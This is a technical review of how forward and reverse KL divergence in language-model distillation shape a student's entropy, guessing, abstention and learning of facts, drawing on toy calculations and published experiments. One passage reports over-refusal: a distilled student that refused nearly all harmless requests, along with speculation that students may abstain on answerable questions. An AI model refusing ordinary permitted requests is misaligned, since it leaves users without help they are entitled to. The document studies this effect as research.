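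Forward KL makes a limited student spread its probability more widely than reverse KL does. But text to which the teacher assigns low probability is not always false, and reverse KL reduces false statements only under certain conditions. One condition is that training penalizes early tokens for the errors that follow them.

### The bell-curve picture

The usual illustration, found in Gu and colleagues' paper, fits a single bell curve (the student) to a mixture of several (the teacher). Suppose the teacher has two equal peaks at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The forward-KL fit matches the mixture's mean and variance, so its centre is at 0, between the peaks. At that point, the student's curve is about 28 times as high as the teacher's. The reverse-KL fit covers one peak and misses the other.

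Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, object that this picture depends on the bell curve's single peak and continuous axis, neither of which applies to language models. A student can give high probability to any number of tokens, and tokens have no order, so no token lies "between" Paris and Lyon. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single next-token distribution, the gradient of either KL with respect to the logits is zero only when the student equals the teacher. In their simulations, students trained with either KL matched the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape, within about 250 passes through the data.

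Their simulated student could set every logit freely, so it had no capacity gap. The result shows that neither KL makes a student cover or drop answers when the student has enough capacity and training, but it doesn't show what happens otherwise. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) makes this point in reply and adds that small students rarely have enough of either. Consistent with this, Zucchet and Linderman show that the two KLs have nearly the same gradient once the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is close to 1 for every token, including the rare ones.

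Most developers stop training long before the student reaches an optimum, so the speed at which each KL corrects different errors also matters. Wu and colleagues found that early in training, forward KL fits the teacher's high-probability tokens first, while reverse KL fits its low-probability tokens first. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studies how long a student takes to adopt a token that the teacher prefers but to which the student initially assigns a very low probability, q. With forward KL, the time grows at most with the logarithm of 1/q. With reverse KL, it grows at least roughly as a power of 1/q, but the proven exponent is only about 0.08 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so the theorem by itself guarantees only a modest gap. The two findings are compatible because they concern different errors. Reverse KL quickly lowers student probabilities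 that are too high but is slow to raise those that are too low.

When Wu and colleagues distilled real models without changing the training text, neither forward nor reverse KL was consistently better. On one set of instructions, a small GPT-2 student scored 23.5 for overlap with reference answers under forward KL and 22.6 under reverse KL, while a TinyLLaMA student scored 22.2 under forward KL and 24.0 under reverse KL.

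Something like the valley between the peaks does exist for whole answers. Suppose a teacher is unsure which of two painters a question means. It writes "born in 1871 in Paris" 49% of the time, "born in 1873 in Lyon" 49% of the time, and each mismatched pair 1% of the time. The student is too weak to keep track of the year it has just written, so it chooses the city independently. The definitions then give the following results:

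- **Forward KL** gives each year and each city a probability of one half. Half of the student's answers therefore combine one painter's year with the other's city, compared with 2% of the teacher's.
- **Sequence-level reverse KL** reduces the mismatched answers to about 5%. But the student now gives the details of one painter about 95% of the time, although the teacher was evenly split.
- **Token-level reverse KL**, as in GKD, leaves half of the answers mismatched. The student matches the teacher's even split between the years, and its best compromise on the city is also an even split.

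The failure in the standard argument is therefore real. Sequence-level reverse KL reduces it but creates false certainty about which painter the question refers to. Reversing the KL separately at each token does not reduce the failure.

### Why forward KL raises entropy

Zucchet and Linderman replace the bell curve with a toy language model. Each context, meaning a prompt and the text so far, has a fixed random vector of 128 numbers. The student multiplies this vector by a weight matrix and converts the result into probabilities for 64 tokens. The teacher has a separate distribution for each context, but the student must use the same weights for all of them. The student can match the teacher almost exactly when there are few contexts, but not when there are thousands, so the number of contexts sets the size of the capacity gap.

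For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman derive a result that also holds for full-sized language models. They start from the condition that, at an optimum, no small change to the student's weights can reduce the loss. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) write out this condition in general form in *Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation*. Zucchet and Linderman apply it to one change, multiplying all the student's logits by 1 + ε, which a language model can always do by rescaling its last layer.

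Write z(v) for the student's logit on token v. Then ln Q(v) = z(v) − ln Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As ε moves away from zero, the forward KL in one context changes at the rate

Σ Q(v) z(v) − Σ P(v) z(v)

At the optimum this rate must average zero over all contexts, since otherwise making the student slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss. The constant ln Z is the same in both sums, so we can replace z(v) with ln Q(v):

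average of Σ Q(v) ln Q(v) = average of Σ P(v) ln Q(v)

The left side is minus the student's entropy. The right side is minus the teacher's entropy, minus the forward KL that remains. Changing the signs gives

average H(Q) = average H(P) + average KL(P‖Q)

So the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the forward KL that remains after training. In the painter example from the background section, the teacher's entropy is 0.056 nats, and the student gives Paris a probability of 0.696 for every painter. The remaining forward KL averages 0.558 nats over the hundred painters, and adding it to the teacher's entropy gives the student's entropy of 0.614 nats.

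The identity requires the student to be at a forward-KL optimum, but not to be good or even close to the teacher. It applies to the contexts on which the student trained. These can come from any source as long as the gradient excludes the student's influence on them, so the identity covers on-policy forward KL as well as logit matching. It also covers ordinary training on text, where the "teacher" is the unknown distribution that produced the text. The student's entropy can still fall during training if the teacher's is low, because the increase is relative to the teacher, not to the student's starting point.

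The identity holds on average across contexts, so a student can be too certain in one context and too uncertain in another. If the network can rescale its logits separately in each context, the identity holds in each one.

This supports the claim that forward KL spreads probability more widely, without relying on bell curves. Zucchet and Linderman write that a student that cannot match its teacher ends up uncertain, not overconfident. But the identity gives only the amount of extra entropy, not which tokens receive it. Some may go to harmless synonyms. In the painters example, all of it is uncertainty the student ought to have, although the student still states its guesses as fact.

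### When reverse KL lowers entropy and when it raises it

The same method gives no such identity for reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman can show only that, on average, the student's log-probabilities vary no more than the teacher's do over the tokens the student writes. This limits how uneven the student's distribution can be, but it doesn't determine whether its entropy is above or below the teacher's.

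Rewriting the divergence shows why either is possible:

KL(Q‖P) = −Σ Q(v) ln P(v) − H(Q)

The first term of reverse KL is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely token. The second rewards the student for spreading its probability across tokens. If the student can match the teacher, the two terms balance when their distributions are the same. If it can't, the outcome depends on what it has to compromise between.

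*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the best compromise for a student that learns from several disagreeing teachers. Forward KL gives the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities. Reverse KL gives the normalized geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities, takes the root and rescales the results to sum to 1. The same algebra applies to a single teacher when the student cannot tell several contexts apart. The arithmetic mean leaves some probability on an option if even one context supports it. Reverse KL favours options that are acceptable in all those contexts, because the geometric mean nearly eliminates any option that even one context rules out.

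Suppose the student cannot tell two contexts apart. The teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 in one context, and 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49 in the other. Token A is acceptable in both, and under reverse KL the student's probability for it rises to 0.78. The table compares the resulting entropy with the entropy in the painters example, first with 70 Parisians in a hundred and then with 50.

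| What the student confuses | Teacher's entropy | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contexts that share an acceptable token | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Painters, 70 from Paris and 30 from Lyon | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Painters, 50 from each city | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL lowers the student's entropy below the teacher's only in the first row, where the student can favor a shared option. The painters example has no shared option, because the teacher names a different city for each group with near certainty. The student's best compromise is therefore far less certain than the teacher. With an even split between the groups, forward and reverse KL give the same result.

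Luong and colleagues describe another way in which reverse KL can make a student overconfident. They split the divergence at one token into two parts, where q is the student's probability for the main token:

KL(Q‖P) = [mismatch on main token versus all others] + (1 − q) × [mismatch among the others]

A student can shrink the second part of the loss by learning the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens or by raising q, its own probability for the main token. Suppose the teacher gives the main token 0.6, and the student can't reduce the mismatch among the others below 1 nat. The loss is then smallest when q is about 0.80, so the student is more certain than its teacher because it predicts the alternatives poorly. In Luong and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for forward KL, and were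 also more confident than their teachers.

Zucchet and Linderman's simulations show both effects. Once training had converged, forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL usually left it with less, but left it with more when there were too many contexts or the teacher's distribution was too diffuse. Too many contexts produce conflicts like those between the painters. With a diffuse teacher, ln P(v) is nearly the same for every token, so the first term in the rewritten divergence barely depends on the student's distribution, and minimizing the divergence mostly means raising the student's entropy.

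When the teacher is almost uniform, forward and reverse KL both reduce to the squared difference between the two models' logits. The student fits the part of the teacher's logits that its weights can represent and leaves out the rest, so its logits are smaller and its distribution is flatter. With vectors of length h and n contexts, where n is larger than h, the student's entropy falls below the maximum by, on average, only h/n times as much as the teacher's does. With the paper's default of 128 dimensions and 2,048 contexts, this fraction is one sixteenth, so if the teacher's entropy is 0.1 nats below the maximum, the student's is only about 0.006 nats below it.

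The lower-entropy case seems more common in practice, since reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's in their experiments on real language models. They still expect it to do so in some individual contexts.

Divergences that interpolate between forward and reverse KL don't always give intermediate results. Early in training, the toy student's entropy fell smoothly as the Jensen–Shannon weight moved from the forward KL end to the reverse KL end. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at a weight that depended on the task's difficulty. Computing the divergence over only the k most likely tokens also affects entropy. Early in training, when the k tokens were those the student ranked highest, rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 left entropy roughly unchanged. Grouping all remaining tokens into one extra category raised entropy, especially when k was small. Two developers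 who both report using "reverse KL" may therefore get students with different levels of uncertainty.

### Unlikely text is not always false

If forward KL makes the student put probability on text that is unlikely under the teacher, that text is not necessarily a hallucination. Kim and Rush's translation teacher gave its own greedy output a probability of only 1.3% on average, so it must have given most correct translations very low probability. A teacher can also give a correct answer low probability because it has learned a fact wrong, or because it puts most of its probability on one way of answering.

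Di and colleagues show that reverse KL can do better or much worse than forward KL when two teachers are combined. In their example, an expert teacher with 90% of the weight gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and a second teacher has the remaining 10%. If the second teacher spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, reverse KL gives the correct answer about 98%, against 90% for forward KL. But if the second teacher gives the correct answer a probability near zero, its probability under reverse KL can fall arbitrarily close to zero, while forward KL always keeps it at 89% or more.

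In this example, the correct answer's probability falls to one half only when the second teacher gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. Probabilities this small can arise for whole answers. If a teacher makes the wrong answer three times as likely as the correct one at each of 40 tokens, it makes the whole wrong answer about 10¹⁹ times as likely. The example is also relevant to distillation from a single teacher, because Di and colleagues suggest treating the student's starting point as a second teacher. Reverse KL could then suppress a fact to which the student initially gives almost no probability, even though the real teacher gives it a high one.

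Text can be false even when the teacher assigns it high probability, because the teacher has learned some false claims and because it may continue a student's early mistake with sentences consistent with that mistake. Text can also be true and likely under the teacher while the student has no basis for it. For example, a student that guesses "Paris" for a painter it has no information about is sometimes right, and the teacher then gives that answer a probability of 99%. No divergence from the teacher can identify this as a guess, because it compares only the two models' probabilities and does not measure what information the student has.

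### Two people the student cannot tell apart

Whether a student guesses or abstains depends partly on whether the teacher ever abstains. Suppose the student cannot distinguish two people, one born in Paris and the other in Lyon. For each person, the teacher outputs "I don't know" 10% of the time. When it does answer, it names the right city 99% of the time and the other person's city 1% of the time. Each response starts with either "I don't know" or "Born in", and the city follows "Born in" as a separate token. The illustrative figures below are computed from the definitions and assume that the student reaches the optimum of each objective.

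| | "I don't know" | Right city | Wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10% | 89.1% | 0.9% |
| SeqKD on the teacher's single most likely answer | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Forward KL | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Token-level reverse KL, without gradients through sampling | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Sequence-level reverse KL | 36% | 32% | 32% |

Forward KL gives the arithmetic mean. The teacher abstains 10% of the time for both people, so the student does too, and it splits the remaining 90% evenly between the cities. SeqKD does worse if the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely answer, because "I don't know" then never appears in the training text. A low teacher temperature has almost the same effect. At 0.1, the setting in some of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's 10% chance of abstaining falls below one in a billion.

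Token-level reverse KL gives the same result as forward KL. At the opening, the student can match the teacher's 10% and 90% probabilities exactly. When naming the city, it averages two opposite preferences and gives each option a probability of one half. The two decisions are independent, as in the earlier example of the painters' biographies. Training on the teacher's text instead of the student's would not change this result.

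Sequence-level reverse KL does connect them, giving the normalized geometric mean of the probabilities of whole answers. For each city the geometric mean is √(0.891 × 0.009) = 0.0895, and for "I don't know" it is 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 32% for each city and 36% for "I don't know".

The same figures follow from multiplying the teacher's probability for each opening by e^(−d), where d is the reverse KL added by the rest of the answer. Guessing the city adds 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats, while "I don't know" adds none. "Born in" therefore has a weight of 0.9 × e^(−1.61) = 0.18, against 0.1 for "I don't know". For a person the student does know, d would be close to zero and the student would abstain only 10% of the time, as the teacher does. The extra abstention therefore occurs on people the student does not know.

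In this example, reversing the KL at each token changes nothing, but penalizing the opening for the later error cuts wrong answers from 45% to 32%. The gain comes entirely from answering less often. When the student does name a city, it is still wrong half the time, and it gives fewer right answers overall. This objective usually makes students more certain, but here it raises entropy over whole answers to 1.10 nats, compared with 0.95 under forward KL.

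The result depends heavily on the teacher. If the teacher abstains 1% of the time instead of 10%, the student abstains only 5% of the time and is wrong 48% of the time. If the teacher never abstains, every objective leaves the student wrong half the time, because minimizing a divergence from the teacher cannot make the student give an answer that the teacher never gives. A more certain teacher makes the student abstain more. If the teacher names the right city in 99.9% of its answers, the penalty for guessing is larger, and the student's abstention rises to 64%.

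How the answer is split into tokens also affects the abstention rate. If the teacher answered in one word, so that "Unknown", "Paris" and "Lyon" were alternatives for the same token, token-level reverse KL would also give 36% abstention.

### Charging early tokens for later errors

Strauss and colleagues prove the general rule behind this example. The gradient of sequence-level reverse KL equals that of token-level reverse KL towards an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability for each token is the original teacher's probability multiplied by e^(−D), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. D is the current reverse KL between the student and the original teacher over the rest of the answer, given that token. They call this reweighting a future agreement bias because it steers the student towards tokens after which the two models agree.

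For the two people, the models disagree after "Born in" because the student doesn't know the answer. But D includes disagreement from any cause, and small differences in wording add up over a long answer. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 4 nats, which cuts the weight of its opening by a factor of about 55. A short stock phrase avoids nearly all of this reduction. MiniLLM's length normalization should weaken the effect.

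In a safety experiment, Strauss and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the student trained with sequence-level reverse KL refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student can match the teacher more easily on them than on helpful answers, which vary much more. Token-level training with forward KL, reverse KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. The sequence-level objective also produced over-refusal with a Gemma teacher and student.

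"I don't know" is also short and formulaic, so a sequence-level student might abstain on questions it could have answered, because the full answers are long. Such a student would make fewer false statements, so it would look better if only hallucinations were counted. The experiment tested refusals of requests, not answers to factual questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Agreement with the teacher can also lead a student to the wrong answer. Strauss and colleagues trained a small network to make a sequence of 15 left-or-right choices, where only going left every time is correct. Their teacher almost always goes left, but after a wrong first step it chooses at random. The untrained student also chooses at random, so the two initially agree perfectly on the wrong branch. On the correct branch, they disagree by about 55 nats over the remaining 14 steps. The teacher's preference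 for the correct first step contributes only about 9 nats, so sequence-level training first drove the student to the wrong branch, and the student recovered only after it had learned the later steps. In a theoretical version of the task, the recovery time grows exponentially with the square of the path's length, while the number of updates needed for token-level training grows only slightly faster than linearly with the length.

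In that case the error is temporary, because the student can eventually match the teacher. Di and colleagues give an example in which the error remains even at the optimum. One teacher, an expert with 90% of the weight, gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99. The other teacher always guesses between two tokens. After the wrong first token the expert guesses too, so the teachers agree there. Under sequence-level reverse KL, the optimal student gives the correct first token a probability of about 98% for a one-token answer and 85% for a 40-token answer, and the probability drops below 50% at 68 tokens. Under forward KL, it stays at 94% for any length.

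The bias can help if the student and teacher already give high probability to the same correct method of solving a problem. The student can then learn that method quickly with sequence-level training, while token-level training pushes it towards the teacher's most likely method, even if that method is harder to learn.

Sequence-level training can also make gradients noisier. According to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the worst-case variance of the gradient grows with the fourth power of an answer's length for sequence-level training, compared with the square for token-level training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise that sets the discount factor on later tokens between 0 and 1. In the two-person example, a factor of 0.5 would give about 20% abstention and 40% wrong answers, roughly halfway between the token-level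 and sequence-level results.

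## Experiments on facts the student does not know

In the painters example, we assume that we know which facts the student lacks. With real models, researchers must either test which facts the student knows before training it or invent facts that no model could already have been trained on.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the factual knowledge of Google's PaLM 2-S model before fine-tuning it. They collected 170 answers to each question and called a fact "Unknown" if none was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts.

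The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped as accuracy on separate questions peaked, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. When training continued until the model had memorized everything, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown facts learned. For a model trained only on Unknown facts, the extra training cut accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training set.

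Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were Unknown. After full training, the model trained on the original labels answered 39% of questions correctly and 61% incorrectly. The model trained on the new labels answered 34% correctly and 21% incorrectly, and abstained on 44%. The new labels therefore removed about two thirds of the errors, while the share of correct answers fell slightly.

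In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) varied the labels on unfamiliar questions while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. They expected the model to learn a "blind guess", the single distribution that does best on average over the unfamiliar training questions. In ordinary fine-tuning, this is the average of the training answers, which is also what forward KL gave the student in the painters example. Consistent with this, when the correct answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were always B or C, the model moved towards 50% B and 50% C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was.

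When Kang and colleagues labeled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, abstention no longer depended on familiarity. In distillation, the teacher abstains according to its own knowledge, so if its gaps are unrelated to the student's, its abstentions will be effectively random relative to what the student knows.

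Reinforcement learning produced the same contrast. The reward was +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if the reward for abstaining was also −3 and abstained if it was 0.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the 2024 result with Qwen and Llama models but disputed the usual explanation, that fine-tuning teaches a general habit of guessing. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. If the usual explanation were right, any unknown facts should have this effect. To test this, they invented places and assigned them to countries. When the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, a million new facts cut accuracy on known facts by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, the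 loss was at most 4 points. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence about forgetting, but they don't show how a model responds to questions it could never answer, which is the subject of Schulman's argument and of Kang and colleagues' experiments.

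Their remedy is a form of distillation. They fine-tuned the model on known facts for one pass through the data and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on the new facts with ordinary labels, adding a forward-KL penalty to keep it close to the teacher. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. Forward KL protects old knowledge here, while the new facts come from the labels because the teacher doesn't know them.

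### New facts and new skills

For *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang invented facts that a model can only memorize. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To combine 1234 and 5678 using a table, the model looks up 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, and writes the four results. The prompt never shows the table. The student had learned 20 of the tables in advance and had never seen the other five.

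The skill in these experiments is combining lookups. In a chain, each result feeds into the next step. In a branching tree, the model must work out separate branches, retrieve their results later and combine them in the right order. At the start, the student could solve seven-step chains but almost no trees.

All four teachers began as copies of the student. One then learned the five missing tables, another learned trees, a third learned both, and the fourth stayed unchanged as a control. Because teacher and student were the same size, there was a knowledge gap but essentially no capacity gap. In principle, forward and reverse KL should therefore lead to the same result.

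The student trained on its own text with token-level reverse KL over the full vocabulary. The table gives averages for four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

| What the teacher added | Test | Accuracy | Right at least once in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Tree shapes absent from all training | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Five tables | Single lookups | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Five tables | Seven-step chains of lookups | 0.54% | 2.58% |

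With the control teacher, accuracy was 0.72% on the trees and 0.03% on the single lookups. The skill transferred well, even to new tree shapes, but most of the facts did not. Drawing 32 samples barely helped with single lookups. If the student had known three of the four digits and guessed the last one uniformly at random, it would have found the right answer within 32 samples about 97% of the time. Most failures must therefore have involved several missing digits or a wrong digit that the student was confident in.

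Tang and Yang found the same pattern with real facts. They collected 809 questions about information that became public in 2026, after the student's pre-training data ended. A teacher fine-tuned on the answers scored 84.55%. The student scored 11.25% before distillation and 9.64% afterwards, although distillation used these same questions. In mathematics, however, distillation from a teacher that scored 43.78% raised the student from 17.41% to 23.88%.

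Tang and Yang examined how a Qwen3-4B student solved chains that used the missing tables after reverse-KL training. The student wrote every step, carried each result into the next and marked a final answer, keeping the right format in all the test chains, but most of the lookups were wrong. In one step it wrote 0135 where the table gives 8135. In the published example, a student trained with forward KL under the same teacher wrote the correct entries. On trees, which this teacher could not solve either, the forward-KL student recalled the facts but worked from left to right as if the tree were a chain.

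When the student failed to learn a fact, it therefore gave a fluent wrong answer, as expected from the argument that imitation teaches guessing. But nothing in the experiment encouraged abstention. The student's earlier training always supplied an answer, the teacher always gave one, and the scoring counted a missing answer as an error. No choice of divergence could have taught the student to say "I don't know", as in the two-person example with a teacher that never abstains. The forward-KL student made fewer false statements because it learned more facts, and the scores do not show that it became more cautious about the facts it did not learn.

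A student can learn to abstain through distillation if its teacher abstains. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where the supplied passage does not answer some of the questions. The best existing distillation methods reached correct abstention rates of about 70%. The paper's method, which contrasts a strong teacher with a weak one, reached 71.6% with Qwen3 and 73.0% with Llama. The teacher and student can both see the passage, so when the teacher is right to abstain, the student is too. When the answers have to come from memory, the teacher and student may need to abstain on different questions.

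### The divergence or the student's own text?

Tang and Yang's experiments point to reverse KL as the cause of the failure, although their title attributes it to on-policy distillation. For two models, they varied the divergence and the source of the text separately. The table shows accuracy on single lookups from the missing tables.

| Divergence | Text | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
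| Reverse KL | Student's | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Forward KL | Student's | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Forward KL | Teacher's | 54.05% | 93.00% |

With forward KL, the source of the training text made almost no difference to how many facts the student learned. When both divergences used the teacher's text, the student learned many more facts with forward KL than with reverse KL. The study therefore separates the two choices, and the divergence affected fact learning far more than the source of the text.

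For the skill, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of divergence. Under both divergences, training on the student's own text made correct solutions to unseen trees more probable than training on the teacher's text did. Accuracy was also higher in three of the four comparisons. On the student's text, Qwen3-4B solved 76.4% of the unseen trees after forward KL and 76.8% after reverse KL. On-policy training with forward KL therefore taught many more facts than with reverse KL, and taught the skill almost as well.

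These experiments used one random seed and an unusually simple task. Each correct digit is independent of the others, so an early mistake need not worsen the teacher's prediction of the next digit. In a biography, a false birthplace affects the sentences that follow, so the source of the training text could matter more.

As the three-token example showed, reverse KL is slow to recover an answer that the student has all but dropped. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the general formula, which could explain why reverse KL misses facts. For a token with probability P under the teacher and q under the student, the forward-KL gradient on the student's logit is q − P, as before, and the reverse-KL gradient is

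q × [ln(q/P) − KL(Q‖P)]

Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and one wrong answer the remaining 0.01, while the student gives the right answer 0.0001 and the wrong one 0.9999. The forward-KL gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is −0.99, so a training step raises that logit strongly. The reverse-KL gradient is −0.0014, about 700 times smaller.

The result changes if the student spreads its probability evenly. Suppose it gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1, while the teacher gives the right digit 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the others. The gradient is then −0.89 under forward KL and −0.61 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore has much less trouble teaching this student than correcting one that is confidently wrong.

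Tang and Yang attribute the failure to the student giving the right answer negligible probability, but they also report that during training the student spread its probability over candidates it could not distinguish. The vanishing gradient accounts for only the first. The reverse KL on the missing facts levelled off above zero, but the training schedule was also lowering the learning rate, so a longer run might have taught the student more.

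Tang and Yang also tested three objectives that combine the two KLs, again with Qwen3-4B on its own text. GKD's Jensen–Shannon divergence with β = 0.5 gave 9.1% on the missing facts. Its forward part compares the teacher with an equal mixture of teacher and student, so it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however little probability the student gives the right answer. Jin and colleagues' entropy-aware method gave 13.7%. It adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, and this teacher was certain of its facts. ToDi, which weights forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary, reached 64.3% and also did best on trees, at 86.4%.

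*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar gap in natural language. On news that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had not seen before, accuracy was 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. The runs were otherwise identical. On a tool-use task that the model could already partly do, the gap was smaller (66% against 56%).

Other comparisons change both the KL direction and the source of the text. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the teacher's prompt includes a record of earlier attempts at a task, and the student's does not. On two tasks, forward KL on the teacher's text gave the student 97% and 98% of the benefit of having that record, while reverse KL on the student's text gave it 9% and 0.4%. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the text, because the student rarely made the good decisions itself and so the teacher seldom scored them.

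On-policy reverse KL can sometimes teach facts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that its on-policy method, in which the teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt, taught new knowledge better than ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's 33% in the table experiment also shows that the failure is not absolute. Results may vary because students start with different probabilities for the right answer, but neither study tests this.

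### Facts the teacher is unsure of

The teachers in the table experiment had memorized every fact. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers that are often uncertain. Mid-training comes between pre-training and fine-tuning and continues next-token prediction on a smaller, better corpus. The student was an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It trained on another 60 billion tokens of fixed text, so the distillation was not on-policy.

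The table gives average benchmark scores with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The two KL rows give equal weight to distillation and ordinary next-token prediction.

| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 26.1 | 30.3 |
| With forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 |
| With reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 |

Distillation greatly improved reasoning but reduced factual recall by less than 2 points. No combination of teacher size, KL direction and distillation weight beat ordinary training on recall. When the student instead started from random weights, moderate forward-KL distillation tended to improve both reasoning and recall.

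To explain the difference, He and colleagues sorted questions from three factual tests into five groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where the teacher was least certain. Most of the facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore ones on which the teacher gives little guidance.

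They then measured how strongly training pushes the student towards the correct token. Under both forward and reverse KL, the push on the highest-entropy facts was about half as strong as in training with next-token prediction alone. Since next-token prediction made up half of the loss in the KL runs, the distillation half must have contributed almost nothing to the push.

The student's low probability for the correct token may explain this for reverse KL. Forward KL has little effect when the teacher gives the correct token only slightly more probability than the student does. It can therefore raise the student's probability for that token only as far as the teacher's, so Tang and Yang's teachers, which know all the facts, are its best case.

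He and colleagues' remedy, **Switch Distillation**, uses the teacher only where it is confident. In each batch, the 20% of tokens with the lowest teacher entropy get a reverse-KL loss, and the rest get ordinary next-token prediction. This recovered part of the lost recall and gave the best reasoning scores. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the Switch Distillation model averaged 28.2 on factual recall, compared with 27.5 for the model without distillation. Using forward KL on the selected tokens instead lowered mid-training recall by only 0.2 points. Selecting tokens at random lowered it by 0.8 points and reasoning by 6.5, so the choice of tokens mattered more here than the choice of KL.

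The factual tests count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the students guessed or abstained on the other questions. Switch Distillation might even encourage guessing, because where the teacher is unsure, the student trains on a hard label that doesn't convey the teacher's uncertainty. This improves recall if the student can memorize the fact. Otherwise, it has the same effect as training on any other answer the student has no knowledge to support.

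### Gains from what the student could already do

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied what changes during successful on-policy training with reverse KL. They distilled models on mathematics problems and compared the tokens that the student and teacher each ranked highest at every position in the student's text. The share of these tokens that the two models had in common rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but stayed flat in failed runs. In the successful run, the shared tokens held 97 to 99% of each model's probability.

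Li and colleagues then limited the training loss to the shared tokens. This worked nearly as well as using all 16 of the student's top tokens, while training on only the unshared ones did much worse. Successful training therefore mostly shifted probability among tokens that both models already favoured. If a student ranks a painter's true birthplace far down its list, this process can do little to raise it.

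They also conclude that a teacher must offer "new knowledge". The teachers that helped most in their experiments had gained their advantage from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Tang and Yang would call that advantage a skill, so the two conclusions may not conflict. Larger teachers from the student's own training pipeline helped much less, even though they scored higher.

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) questions whether the gains from on-policy distillation come from matching the teacher. Students trained only on answers with noisy teacher scores improved about as fast as students trained on all answers. According to Tang and Yang's summary of the same work, suppressing the student's own low-probability tokens, without any teacher, can improve reasoning as much as on-policy distillation does. This sharpening adds no facts, and on a factual question it would make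 the student more certain of whichever answer it already preferred.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how far distillation moves students beyond what they could already do. It distilled Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, using sampled-token reverse KL, and drew 32 or 48 answers to each mathematics problem before and after training. Problems that a student had never solved before training made up 23 to 60% of the tests (with the three benchmarks weighted equally) but contributed at most an eighth of the gain. In all 27 comparisons, the student's single-answer accuracy after distillation was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in its 32 or 48 attempts before training.

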